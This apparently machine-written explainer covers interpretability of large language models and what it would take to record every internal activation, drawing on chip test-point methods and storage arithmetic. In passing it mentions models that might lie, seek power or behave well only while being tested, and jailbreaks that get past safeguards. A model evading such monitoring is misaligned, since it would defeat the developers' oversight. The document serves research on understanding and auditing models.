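# Can developers fully know what happens inside large AI models, and could every internal signal be monitored?

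## What developers can see inside a model, and what fully knowing it would mean

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The model is an artificial neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. Its developers can read every one of those numbers, including the ones that exist only for an instant while the model works out an answer, but they say they do not understand how it arrives at its answers. A research field called interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it.

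### Where the numbers come from

People write two parts of a language model, the architecture and the training procedure. The architecture specifies which operations the program carries out on its input, and in what order. The training procedure sets the model's weights (also called parameters), the numbers that determine how the program turns input into output. Nobody knows how to choose good weights in advance, so developers start with random ones, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) explains, and have the model predict the next word in many passages of existing text. After each prediction, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely, repeating this trillions of times. Later training adjusts the weights further, for instance towards answers that human raters prefer. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use.

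Developers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn", according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Lillicrap and Kording note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network able to learn to recognise objects in pictures, and that students can learn how this code works. They could offer no comparable explanation of the trained network's millions of weights. Large language models have billions of weights, and some models have trillions.

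### One token through the model

Nearly all current language models use an architecture called the transformer, which works on tokens. These are words or parts of words, and a program called a tokenizer splits text into them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291. To show what happens next, this section follows "is", the last token of the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", through the model.

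The program first looks up the token's identifier in a table of weights and copies the matching row, a list that can contain tens of thousands of numbers in a large model. Engineers call this step embedding. The copied row is the token's first set of activations. An activation is any number the model computes while it processes a particular input.

That list then becomes a running sum. Every later layer takes the sum as its input, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers exchange information only through it. Each token has its own stream. If h is the stream of "is" as it enters a layer, the layer performs two additions (leaving out a rescaling step):

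h′ = h + Attention(h, streams of the earlier tokens)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information from one token to another. Each attention layer has several units, called heads, that work in parallel. A head multiplies the stream of "is" by one matrix of weights to get a "query", and the streams of all the tokens so far by another matrix to get "keys". It compares the query with each key and turns the comparisons into proportions that sum to one. It then computes further values from the same streams, mixes them in these proportions, and adds the result to the stream of "is". This can carry the information that the prompt concerns Dallas to the position where the model produces its answer. The matrices are weights, but the proportions are activations because they depend on the prompt, although engineers call them "attention weights".

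The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, contains the neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers in h′ by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, a single number, is the neuron's activation for that token. A second set of weights converts the activations of all the layer's neurons into a list of numbers that the program adds to the stream. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers, according to Elhage and colleagues. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers.

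After the last layer, the stream of "is" equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have added. A final matrix of weights turns this sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the program converts the scores into probabilities. If "Austin" gets the highest score, the program will probably choose it, append it to the text and start again. One run from the input tokens to a prediction of the next token is called a forward pass. If "Chicago" replaces "Dallas" in the input, the weights stay the same, but the activations change from that word onward.

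### Four things that knowing a model can mean

Developers can place a test point, a few lines of code that copy out an activation, wherever the program computes one. Quanta Magazine likens the resulting data to a perfect map of a person's brain with a separate electrode on each neuron. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers can also replicate and manipulate what happens inside a language model, which nobody can do comprehensively with a brain. For the Dallas prompt, this *access* gives developers every weight and activation, enough to redo the arithmetic and get the same probabilities each time, but none of those numbers is labeled "Texas". Anthropic, the developer of Claude, acknowledges that opening the black box doesn't necessarily help, because inside is a long list of numbers.

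*Description* would let a researcher label patterns of activations, such as one that appears when a text concerns Texas and another that appears when it concerns capital cities. These labels would be a real gain over the bare list, but they wouldn't show what the patterns do. Barez and colleagues stress that a classifier trained to read some property off a model's activations shows only that the information is there. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

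An *explanation* is an account of why this output occurred. For the Dallas prompt, the obvious candidate is a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Anthropic's researchers studied this example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they report that they could see an internal step representing Texas and manipulate it. The manipulation is the stronger evidence for this route. If a researcher overwrites the Texas pattern with the pattern for another state and the answer changes to that state's capital, the pattern was part of the cause.

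If the answer stays "Austin", the result is harder to interpret. The pattern may not have contributed to the answer, a second route may have led directly from Dallas to Austin, or other components may have taken over the work of the altered one. Researchers have observed this last effect, which Quanta Magazine describes as "emergent self-repair". Even a successful test leaves the explanation incomplete, because it confirms one causal route without showing how many others there are.

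*Prediction* means saying in advance how the model will behave on inputs that nobody has tried, such as a question about Dallas that misspells the city's name, is written in Finnish, or follows ten pages arguing that Dallas is in Oklahoma. Running the model on one of these prompts shows only how it responds to that prompt. A developer who wants to know whether a model will ever explain how to make a nerve agent cannot run every prompt that somebody might type.

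These four do not form a sequence in which each depends on the one before. A tester who has watched a model answer a thousand questions about state capitals can reasonably predict how it will handle the next one without knowing how it works inside. But the prediction is only reliable if the next question resembles the earlier ones, because two models with identical outputs can compute them in very different ways, one by a method that generalises and the other by a brittle shortcut. Conversely, a complete explanation of one output may reveal little about the next.

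In a very small model, the four are nearly the same. Elhage and colleagues begin with a transformer that has no layers, only the embedding table and the final matrix. It can only predict each token from the one before it, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Multiplying the two matrices gives a table of such pairs, which describes the model, explains each output and predicts every future one.

Lillicrap and Kording give a reason to expect that this will not hold for larger models. They argue that people understand a system only when they have a compact account of it. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found such a list for the board game Go, and any short list of rules leaves out a great deal that would improve play. They expect a broadly capable network to resemble Go, because so much of what it has to know consists of facts that cannot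 be derived from rules. Their example is that balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns. That Dallas is in Texas is the same sort of fact.

The argument is a conjecture, and its authors allow that someone may yet invent an intermediate language for describing trained networks briefly. It is also a stronger argument against fully describing what a model has stored than against describing how the model retrieves it, because the retrieval method might have a short description even if the stored information does not.

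### Opacity and transparency

Philosophers of science encountered a version of this problem in computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process *epistemically opaque* to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know them all. He holds that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

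Whether a model is opaque under this definition depends on which elements are relevant, and Humphreys adds that this depends on the kind of process. (One mathematician needs to see a step in a proof that another would skip as trivial.) If every activation is relevant, a large language model is essentially opaque and will remain so, because no human could take in all the numbers behind even a modest conversation. If the relevant elements are steps such as the one representing Texas, the definition doesn't settle whether the model is essentially opaque. In both cases, the definition concerns access and explanation, meaning whether a human mind, rather than a hard disk, can hold the steps that lead from input to output. It doesn't cover prediction, because an opaque process may still be perfectly regular. *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* observes that opacity need not be total, since Humphreys's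 wording allows for knowing more or fewer of the elements.

Even with complete access to a system, people may be unable to describe what is happening inside it. Humphreys quotes an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, in which a computer follows every molecule in a glass of water. Its owner would have "a mountain of computer tape" but no way to recognise the turbulence or the temperature in it. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), Humphreys later ascribed a "representational opacity" to deep neural networks, meaning that no one can tell how such a network represents the thing it models.

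In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Kathleen Creel (2020) uses three concepts where Humphreys uses one. *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it actually ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data. It is the closest of the three to access, and a full log of activations would supply much of it, but not all. Creel mentions two faults that don't show up in the code: cosmic rays that flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and risk scores for defendants that rest on racially skewed arrest records.

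*Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm, including what the parts do and how they work together. It corresponds to description and to the part of explanation that links one component to the next. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm the whole system follows, meaning the high-level rules that turn any input into an output. It extends explanation from one output to all of them, and would also provide the best possible basis for prediction. Creel notes that a system built by machine learning contains two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one that results from it. Developers of a language model know the learning algorithm because they wrote it.

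The three do not always occur together, and neural networks are one of her examples. She writes that someone with the weights and a new image could trace the response of each of a network's thousands of neurons and so work out how the network will classify the image, at least if the network is fairly small. That person would still not know why the network classified the image correctly, or how much each neuron contributed.

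Creel disagrees here with Humphreys, who in an earlier book imagined making a computation transparent by slowing it down until a human could examine each step. Creel replies that the examination could take longer than a lifetime, and that even with unlimited time, checking every step would not be enough to understand how the steps interact to produce the result. She also denies that following one input to its output makes a whole program transparent, since the path might be an easy one, such as one that leads straight to an error message. By that standard, a flawless account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces "Austin" would explain only that answer, not the model as a whole.

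Creel's reasoning establishes that access to a model does not amount to description, explanation or prediction, but not that researchers with complete access could never attain them. The networks she had in mind were also far smaller than today's language models. We therefore need evidence to determine which of these four kinds of knowledge people can attain for a large model, and whether reading every signal inside it would be enough to attain them.

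## What developers and surveyed researchers say they understand

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn "that we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology.

In the rest of the essay, Amodei makes clear that he means something narrower by that sentence than total ignorance. When a model summarises a financial document, he writes, developers have no idea "at a specific or precise level" why it chooses certain words over others, or why it occasionally makes a mistake when it is usually accurate. He is saying that they lack an explanation in the sense of the previous section. He also says that they can't predict some of the behaviour that matters most. Because they don't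 understand the mechanisms, they cannot meaningfully foresee unintended harmful actions, and they can discover a jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards) only by trying it.

He does claim some knowledge. In a footnote he compares models to economies, snowflakes and the developing brain, whose general principles people understand but not their details. He also reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million activation patterns that represent recognisable concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more. If that guess is right, Anthropic had found at most about 3 percent of them.

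### The goal for 2027

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic aimed, by 2027, to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He likens this to a brain scan that would have a high probability of revealing a tendency to lie or seek power, or a weakness that jailbreaks could exploit. That goal is more modest than understanding a model, because a developer could meet it without being able to explain why the model wrote one ordinary sentence.

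It would be hard to tell whether Anthropic had met the goal. Amodei gives no list of problems and no detection rate, so "reliably" and "most" could mean many things, and "by 2027" could mean the start or end of that year. The 2027 date is probably what he wants rather than what he expects, because elsewhere in the essay he says he would bet strongly that interpretability will become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, which means between 2030 and 2035. He wants the earlier date because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

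Amodei's 2027 target is for detecting problems in models, but AFP's *Inner workings of AI an enigma* (2025) reported that he was optimistic that the key to fully deciphering AI would emerge within two years. He does say the field has been trying to build an instrument that would "fully reveal" a model's inner workings, but he doesn't give 2027 as the date for it. Anh Nguyen, a computer scientist at Auburn University, told AFP that he agreed about 2027, but he was also talking about detection, in his case of biases and harmful intentions.

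In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's stress-testing of alignment (how well a model keeps to its intended goals), wrote that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in their Axios column *Behind the Curtain*, quote him as adding that auditors would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability, to keep up. Hubinger did not mention the 2027 goal, and the difficulty of detecting a problem can vary between models. Still, his remarks suggest that existing tools did not yet detect most problems reliably.

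The same column quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who wrote that week that AI was getting extremely capable and that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". Altman was writing about AI's effects on the world, which engineers may be unable to foresee even if they understand every part of a machine, so his remark is not another admission that models are opaque.

### Researchers outside Anthropic

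Amodei's account matches what researchers elsewhere report. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who did early work on interpretability, as saying in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that tries to reverse-engineer models, told AFP that understanding all of a large language model was incredibly ambitious, and compared it to fully understanding the human brain, which neuroscientists have yet to do.

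Barez and colleagues write in their abstract that people keep building more powerful systems "without fully understanding how they work", and say more strongly in their introduction that "we do not understand how they work". The first wording allows for a good deal of partial knowledge, which most of their survey catalogues. They describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. They are unsure whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that worry them most, such as a model that behaves well only while its developers are testing it.

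The paper surveys research papers rather than polling researchers, so it does not show what share of the field agrees. Its 27 authors come from universities, companies and non-profit groups, and only one lists Anthropic as an employer. Most therefore have no stake in the reputation of Amodei's company, which makes the paper a useful check on his claims.

### "Fully known to us"

Mark Crovella, a professor of computer science at Boston University, seems at first to contradict all of them. In the same AFP report as Amodei and Nanda, he contrasts models with the human brain. He says researchers have "the equivalent of every neuron instrumented" in a model, and that "everything that happens inside the model is fully known to us."

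There is little conflict between Crovella and Amodei over whether models are opaque. Crovella calls the record of what the model computed fully known, which is what the previous section called access, while Amodei is talking about explanation and prediction. Crovella's next sentence is "It's a question of discovering the right way to interrogate that", and earlier in the report he describes the work as observing a model's computations and *trying* to understand them. Both remarks imply that researchers don't yet fully understand those computations.

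Amodei would probably accept Crovella's point that a model differs from a brain because researchers can measure all of it. In his essay, Amodei invites neuroscientists into the field on the ground that it is much easier to collect data on artificial networks than on biological ones. Nanda instead likens models to brains because nobody has managed to understand the whole of either.

One difference may remain. Crovella speaks of discovering the right way to interrogate the data, but he assumes that one exists and gives AFP no argument for that.

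### The claim that the problem was solved

In November 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made a much stronger claim in an open letter to President Biden about his executive order on AI. The letter acknowledged that advocates of safety rules often call AI models black boxes, but stated that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", without specifying the advancements.

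Some of the signatories could be expected to know better. If Anyone Builds It names the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, who then headed AI research at Meta. The Press Herald also names Arthur Mensch of Mistral, a French company that builds language models, and the chief executives of Replit and Shopify.

The firm used the same passage in written evidence to a House of Lords committee's inquiry into large language models. The co-signatories had signed only the American letter. The firm was arguing for open-source models, whose weights anyone may download. Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models* argues that academics depend on such models because they cannot afford the computing power to develop their own, and that overbearing regulation would give China an advantage. The black-box passage helped this case because a regulator who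 believes that nobody can tell what a model will do has a reason to restrict its release, and that reason disappears if the problem has been solved.

Interpretability researchers rejected the claim at once. Nanda said almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false, and that it went beyond reasonable misinterpretation. *Lies and deception*, a 2024 article co-written by the journalist Garrison Lovely, reports that DeepMind's head of mechanistic interpretability also called it "massively against the scientific consensus". Casado, who had made the same claim at a US Senate forum, later conceded that it was untrue. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter and called the statement "clearly incorrect", adding, "but I don't care much about that issue".

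These accounts come from the firm's opponents. If Anyone Builds It is the companion website to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superhuman AI, and Lovely was writing against the firm's campaign to defeat SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Their hostility calls for caution about motives, and perhaps about the website's statement that, as far as its authors know, nobody ever asked either government to correct the record. It matters less for the central point, because the disputed sentence is in the firm's own submissions and two people who had put their names to the claim or repeated it gave it up.

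Carmack's remark also shows that a signature can be weak evidence of what the signer thinks. Readers of the letter would have assumed that a famous programmer had considered and endorsed a technical claim, when he had not read it closely. The same caution applies to any joint statement on AI, including those that warn of its dangers.

### Who gains from saying what

Everyone quoted so far has something at stake. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells models, and he writes that the company will try to use interpretability for commercial advantage, especially in industries that will pay for an explanation of a decision. In the same essay, he advertises jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team and argues for export controls on chips to China, partly because a lead over China would give this research more time. He benefits if readers believe that the problem is serious and that Anthropic can solve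 it, so his optimism about the date deserves more suspicion than his admission of ignorance.

He acknowledges that customers avoid using AI in some financial and safety-critical settings because developers cannot fully set limits on its behaviour, and that some uses, such as mortgage assessment, face a legal barrier because lenders must be able to explain their decisions. A company that could truthfully claim to explain its models would therefore have a strong commercial reason to say so.

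Andreessen Horowitz had the opposite incentive, because rules based on the opacity of models could have reduced the value of its investments. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) identifies the firm as an investor in both OpenAI and Facebook, and its co-founder Marc Andreessen as a member of Facebook's board. Lovely is no more trusting of Anthropic, which had by then taken $6 billion from Google and Amazon. He quotes its policy chief, Jack Clark, who thought corporate incentives were "horrendously warped, including ours".

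Academics and safety campaigners have interests too. Interpretability researchers get grants and students because the problem is important and unsolved. Yudkowsky and Soares's case for stopping AI development would be weaker if developers could check what a model was doing. On their website, they guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it would have to be to deal with the big problems in AI. The range is wide because they are guessing.

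The testimony is persuasive because people with opposed interests and no obvious shared motive agree on the main point. A chief executive who sells models, campaigners who want his industry to stop, and a signatory of a letter against regulation all say that nobody has solved the problem. None of the developers quoted here claims they can explain everything a large model does, and the one public claim that came close did not hold up when questioned.

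These reports don't show that a full explanation is impossible. People can say that they don't understand something, but they are much less able to say that nobody ever will, and most of these developers and researchers don't claim that. Amodei expects rapid progress, and Barez and colleagues list "complete mechanistic understanding" among the goals that some researchers still pursue.

Developers would have to meet a high standard to fully understand their models. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. They write that its engineers could have said exactly what every number in it meant, and predicted with some confidence how changing a number would alter the program's play.

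They also describe a case in which Crovella's "right way to interrogate" a model seems to have worked, at least for one question. In 2024 many language models answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, had gathered statistics on which texts most strongly activated each position inside Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model, and trained another model to summarise the results in English. When the researchers asked Llama which number was bigger, some of the strongest activations were associated with the attacks of 11 September, with dates and with Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly.

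Yudkowsky applauded when he saw the demonstration, because he had never watched anyone trace a mistake to something inside a language model and remove it. He also thought the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. Knowing roughly what millions of positions are associated with, he thought, is different from knowing everything about what one of them means.

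## What it would take to record every signal

In electronics, a test point is a small metal pad on a circuit board where an engineer can touch a probe and read the voltage on a wire while the board is running. With a pad on every wire, the engineer could watch every signal that passes between the components. Chip engineers would like to see the inside of a chip in the same way, but they can observe only a small part of it. Some of the reasons also apply to language models.

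### Test points inside chips

A probe can't reach the wires inside a chip, so engineers have to design the chip with circuits for reading them. The cheapest method is boundary scan, an industry standard since 1990, which puts a small storage cell next to each of the chip's signal pins. Engineers read and set these cells through a few extra pins. This lets them see the signals entering and leaving the chip, but not the ones inside it.

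Scan chains reach further into a chip. A chip keeps its state in flip-flops, circuits that each hold one bit from one tick of the clock to the next. In scan mode, the flip-flops connect into a long line, and their contents move along it and out of the chip one bit at a time. According to Arm's *silicon autopsy understanding when chips fail* (2015), this gives full visibility of the signals in the chain, but only for a single instant. That makes it very useful for finding out why a chip has frozen. Basu, Mishra and Patra point out in *Efficient Combination of Trace and Scan Signals for Post Silicon Validation* that the chip has to stop its normal work while the bits move out, which makes scanning less useful for following a computation. A second set of "shadow" flip-flops can take the copy while the chip keeps running, but they take up extra area.

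To follow signals over time, engineers add a trace buffer, a small memory on the chip that records selected signals at every tick. It fills up quickly. *E-QED* (Singh, Barrett and Mitra, 2017) gives figures for the OpenSPARC T2, an open-source design with 500 million transistors and nearly a million flip-flops. Recording only the inputs and outputs of one block, the crossbar that carries data between the processor cores and the cache, would take more than 34 million bits for 1,000 ticks. Some faults cause a visible failure only after millions or even billions of ticks, and by then a buffer of that size has overwritten its record of the cause. Recording a million flip-flops at a billion ticks a second, both round figures, would produce 125 terabytes of data every second.

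A modern chip has billions of internal signals, but engineers can observe only about a hundred of them in any one run (Mishra, Morad and Ziv, *Post-Silicon Validation in the SoC Era*, 2017). They can see a signal only if a wire carries it to a pin or to a memory, so the number of pins and the amount of memory limit how many signals they can observe. Hardware for testing and debugging already takes up 20 percent or more of the area of some chips, and trace buffers also increase power consumption (Tummala, Liu and Vemuri, *Signal Selection Heuristics for Post-Silicon Validation*). Designers have to choose the signals before the chip is made, when nobody knows which faults will turn up, and they rely mainly on experience. If they leave out a signal they need, they usually discover this when they can't trace a failure to its cause, and adding the signal would mean manufacturing a new version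 of the chip.

Recording a subset of the signals can still reveal many of the others, because engineers know the logic that connects them. If a gate outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, then recording a 1 at the output reveals that both inputs were 1. Basu and colleagues use a circuit of eight flip-flops as an example. Recording two of them for five ticks yields 10 bits, from which engineers can work out another 22, so they know 32 of the circuit's 40 states.

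Singh and colleagues use the same principle on a much larger design. They add circuits that compress the signals at the edges of each block into short signatures, and software checks whether the signatures are consistent with the block's logic. In simulations with injected errors, the method narrowed the source of an error to 18 flip-flops on average, after 7 to 13 hours of computing. The added circuits took up 2.5 percent of the chip's area.

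Engineers can read almost any signal in a simulated chip, but Mishra and colleagues estimate that the simulation runs about a billion times more slowly than the finished chip, so that starting an operating system would take years instead of seconds. Reprogrammable test chips run a hundred to a thousand times faster than the simulator, but engineers can read only a few thousand signals on them, and changing which signals they read can take hours.

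Language models largely avoid this trade-off because they are programs, and their activations are numbers that the program can copy. Semiconductor Engineering's *Why AI Systems Are So Hard To Predict* says that engineers can measure the heat and electrical activity of an AI system but don't know what is going on inside the package. That is a fair description of the voltages in the chip, but recording activations doesn't require measuring those voltages.

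### Hooks

A hook is code that serves as a test point in a model. A developer picks a place in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 12, and attaches a short function to it. When a forward pass reaches that place, the function receives the numbers just computed. It can save a copy and let the forward pass continue. It can also return different numbers, which is how researchers overwrite a pattern. Developers can add, move or remove a hook in minutes, whereas a chip designer needs a new chip to observe one more signal.

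Anyone who has a model's weights can record its internal signals. TransformerLens, for example, is a free library that names the standard places inside many open models and attaches hooks to them. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) lists it among the software for an experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The experiment used the stream after one layer, which is a list of 2,304 numbers for each token. Some of its training runs covered about 50 million tokens. At two bytes per number, storing the lists for all those tokens would take about 230 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

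For larger models, Neuronpedia, an open-source platform, offers more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and related data. Its catalogue includes Llama 3.3 70B, which has 70 billion weights, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Visitors can look up the texts that most strongly activate a given neuron or feature, or run their own text through a model and search for the strongest responses. Five terabytes is far too little for a complete record of these models at work, so the platform stores only a selection, as a trace buffer does.

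### The size of a complete record

The following figures are calculated for an imaginary model, not measured on a real one. Its dimensions are round so that anyone can check the arithmetic. The model has 100 layers, each with 40,000 neurons and 100 attention heads, and each token's stream contains 10,000 numbers. It would have about 120 billion weights. These dimensions are realistic for a large model, with about as many layers as GPT-3 and the usual four neurons per layer for each number in the stream.

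Suppose the developers record the stream twice in each layer, once after attention and once after the MLP, along with the activation of every neuron. That makes 20,000 + 40,000 = 60,000 values per layer, or 6 million for the whole model, which take up 12 megabytes at two bytes each. This is the record for one token, which may be only part of a word, such as the "un" in "unhappiness". A person reading one value per second without stopping would need 69 days to read it, and 95 years to read the record of a 500-token answer.

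The record leaves out the proportions in which each attention head mixes information from earlier tokens. With 100 heads in each of 100 layers, each new token adds 10,000 of these proportions for every earlier token in the conversation. Each new token therefore adds more than the last, and once the conversation passes 600 tokens, the proportions outnumber all the values in the record.

| What the developers record | Values for one token | Size at two bytes each |
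|---|---|---|
| Stream, twice per layer | 2 million | 4 megabytes |
| Neurons | 4 million | 8 megabytes |
| Attention proportions, with 10,000 earlier tokens | 100 million | 200 megabytes |
| Each separate multiplication by a weight | about 120 billion | about 240 gigabytes |

The last row shows that "every signal" has no obvious smallest unit. To compute a neuron's activation, the processor adds up the products of 10,000 multiplications without storing them individually. Developers normally count the activation as the signal and ignore the products, which seems reasonable, just as a chip engineer traces a flip-flop and ignores the transistors inside it. But a recording can be called complete only after someone has decided which values count as signals.

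Suppose a company runs this model for the public and processes a trillion tokens a day. Without the attention proportions, the record grows by 12 exabytes (12 million terabytes) a day. At four bytes each, the tokens take up 4 terabytes, so the record is three million times as large as the text it describes.

The record would be somewhat smaller for a mixture-of-experts model, a design that has become common among the largest models. Its layers contain many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The others don't run, so they have no activations to record. If only an eighth of the imaginary model's neurons ran for each token, the record would shrink from 12 megabytes to 5, plus a little for the router's choices. It wouldn't shrink to an eighth because the stream still passes through every layer and has to be recorded.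 A trillion tokens would still fill 5 exabytes.

### The recordings that Google DeepMind made

Google DeepMind has made some of the largest recordings that a company has described. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22,500 terabytes) of activations from Google's Gemma 2 models to train sparse autoencoders. These networks rewrite activations as combinations of a few patterns from a large dictionary.

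Most of that volume, 17 pebibytes, came from running two models on 8 billion tokens of text, which would itself fit on a memory stick. Both models are small, with about 2 billion and 9 billion weights. For the larger one, the researchers report that one list of activations per token, from one place in one layer, fills about 100 tebibytes over the 8 billion tokens. They recorded three such lists in each of 42 layers, so the activations for each token took up about 1.7 megabytes. They stored each number in four bytes, and using two would have halved the total.

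This still left out many signals. The three lists were the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP and the stream at the end of the layer. They don't include the attention proportions or the activations of individual neurons, which the MLP combines to produce its output. If Gemma 2 9B has the usual four neurons for each number in its stream, adding the neurons would have more than doubled the amount of data recorded from it. The researchers used only the stream from Gemma 2 27B, the largest model in the family, and only at three of its 46 layers.

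The successor project covered larger models. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe autoencoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion weights, again at three places per layer. Google DeepMind's announcement of *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data, nearly five times as much as before. This figure is for data in general, so the activations may account for somewhat less.

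At a trillion tokens a day, the imaginary model would fill the first store in under three minutes and the second in about 13. Google DeepMind built those stores for research on a fixed body of text. A company that recorded its public service would need more than a hundred new stores the size of the second every day.

### Getting the data out

The activations also have to leave the processor before they can be stored. If one machine running the imaginary model processed 10,000 tokens a second, it would have to send out 120 gigabytes of activations a second. Lieberum and colleagues needed to read a little over one gibibyte a second from their disks to train a single autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B at full speed. With many training jobs running at once, even that was a problem, so they built a system of servers that let several jobs share each reading of the data.

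The processor reuses its memory by overwriting one layer's activations with those of later layers. If the activations haven't been copied by then, the model has to wait. This delay hardly matters to a researcher who runs a few thousand prompts overnight, but a company serving millions of people would need more processors to handle the same number of users.

Some activations never reach the processor's main memory. Software for running large models usually computes attention in a fused form, combining several steps into one. It loads a small block of queries and keys into the fast memory next to the arithmetic units, works out the proportions for that block, uses them immediately to mix the information, and then discards them. Only the mixture goes back to main memory. This saves a lot of time because moving numbers takes longer than multiplying them. A developer who wants the proportions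 has to switch to a slower version of the code that writes them out, or compute them again from the queries and keys. Either way, the monitored model runs a slightly different program from the one that serves the public.

### Rerunning the model instead

Most of this storage may be unnecessary. A model's activations follow from its weights and its input, so a developer who keeps the weights and the text can run the model again later and record whichever activations are needed. Chip engineers do something similar when they reconstruct 22 states from 10 recorded bits, but the reduction in storage is much larger for a language model. In principle, developers could recover all 12 exabytes of a day's activations from one copy of the weights and 4 terabytes of tokens.

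A rerun also has to reproduce the original run's random choices, because programs usually pick each new token at random, according to the probabilities the model computed. The developer could save the random seed, the number from which the program derived those choices, but it is simpler to save the tokens themselves. The rerun then uses the recorded text instead of choosing tokens again. It is also faster than the original run, because the program can process all the tokens together instead of generating them one at a time.

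Researchers can also change the model's internal signals during a rerun, as they did with the Texas pattern, to test what those signals do. They couldn't run that test on a stored record, even though it would contain the pattern. A saved prompt and a working copy of the model are therefore more useful for explaining an output than the complete set of numbers from the original run.

#### Small differences between runs

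Running a model twice on the same input may not give exactly the same numbers. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions matters. With rounding to three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back down to 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Software for large models often changes the order to suit the hardware and the number of requests being processed at once, so the same question can produce slightly different activations at busy and quiet times.

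These differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens have almost the same score, they can make two runs pick different tokens, and the texts diverge from there. Developers can prevent this by saving the output tokens and making the rerun follow them. The activations will still contain small errors, which a researcher who wants to know whether the model represented Texas can ignore. In a mixture-of-experts model, however, these errors may make the router choose a different expert, which changes a whole group of activations. Developers can guard against that by saving the router's choices, which take up very little space. They can also write code that always adds numbers in the same order, though it runs somewhat slower.

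Chip engineers have a much harder time reproducing errors than language model developers, who can do it far more reliably with a text file. Singh and colleagues explain that chip failures are hard to reproduce exactly because outside signals arrive at unpredictable moments and different parts of a chip run on separate clocks. Mishra and colleagues add that temperature and electrical noise can each hide a fault. Chip engineers count an error as reproducible if it reliably appears once in every few attempts.

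A rerun shows what the program should have computed, so if a faulty processor corrupted a number during the original run, a rerun on a healthy processor will not contain the error. Engineers who reconstruct a chip's signals from a partial trace face the same limit. Singh and colleagues point out that this method can't be used for electrical faults, because it relies on the chip's design and the fault isn't in the design. Creel's run transparency would therefore require some recording of the original run. For a language model this gap is small, since most of the behaviour that worries developers comes from the weights.

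#### What rerunning costs

Rerunning a model to regenerate its activations takes computing power. The Gemma Scope project seems to be evidence for storing them instead, although it used the same data repeatedly to train more than 2,000 autoencoders. Lieberum and colleagues chose storage because they calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them once more, and they expect this to hold in general.

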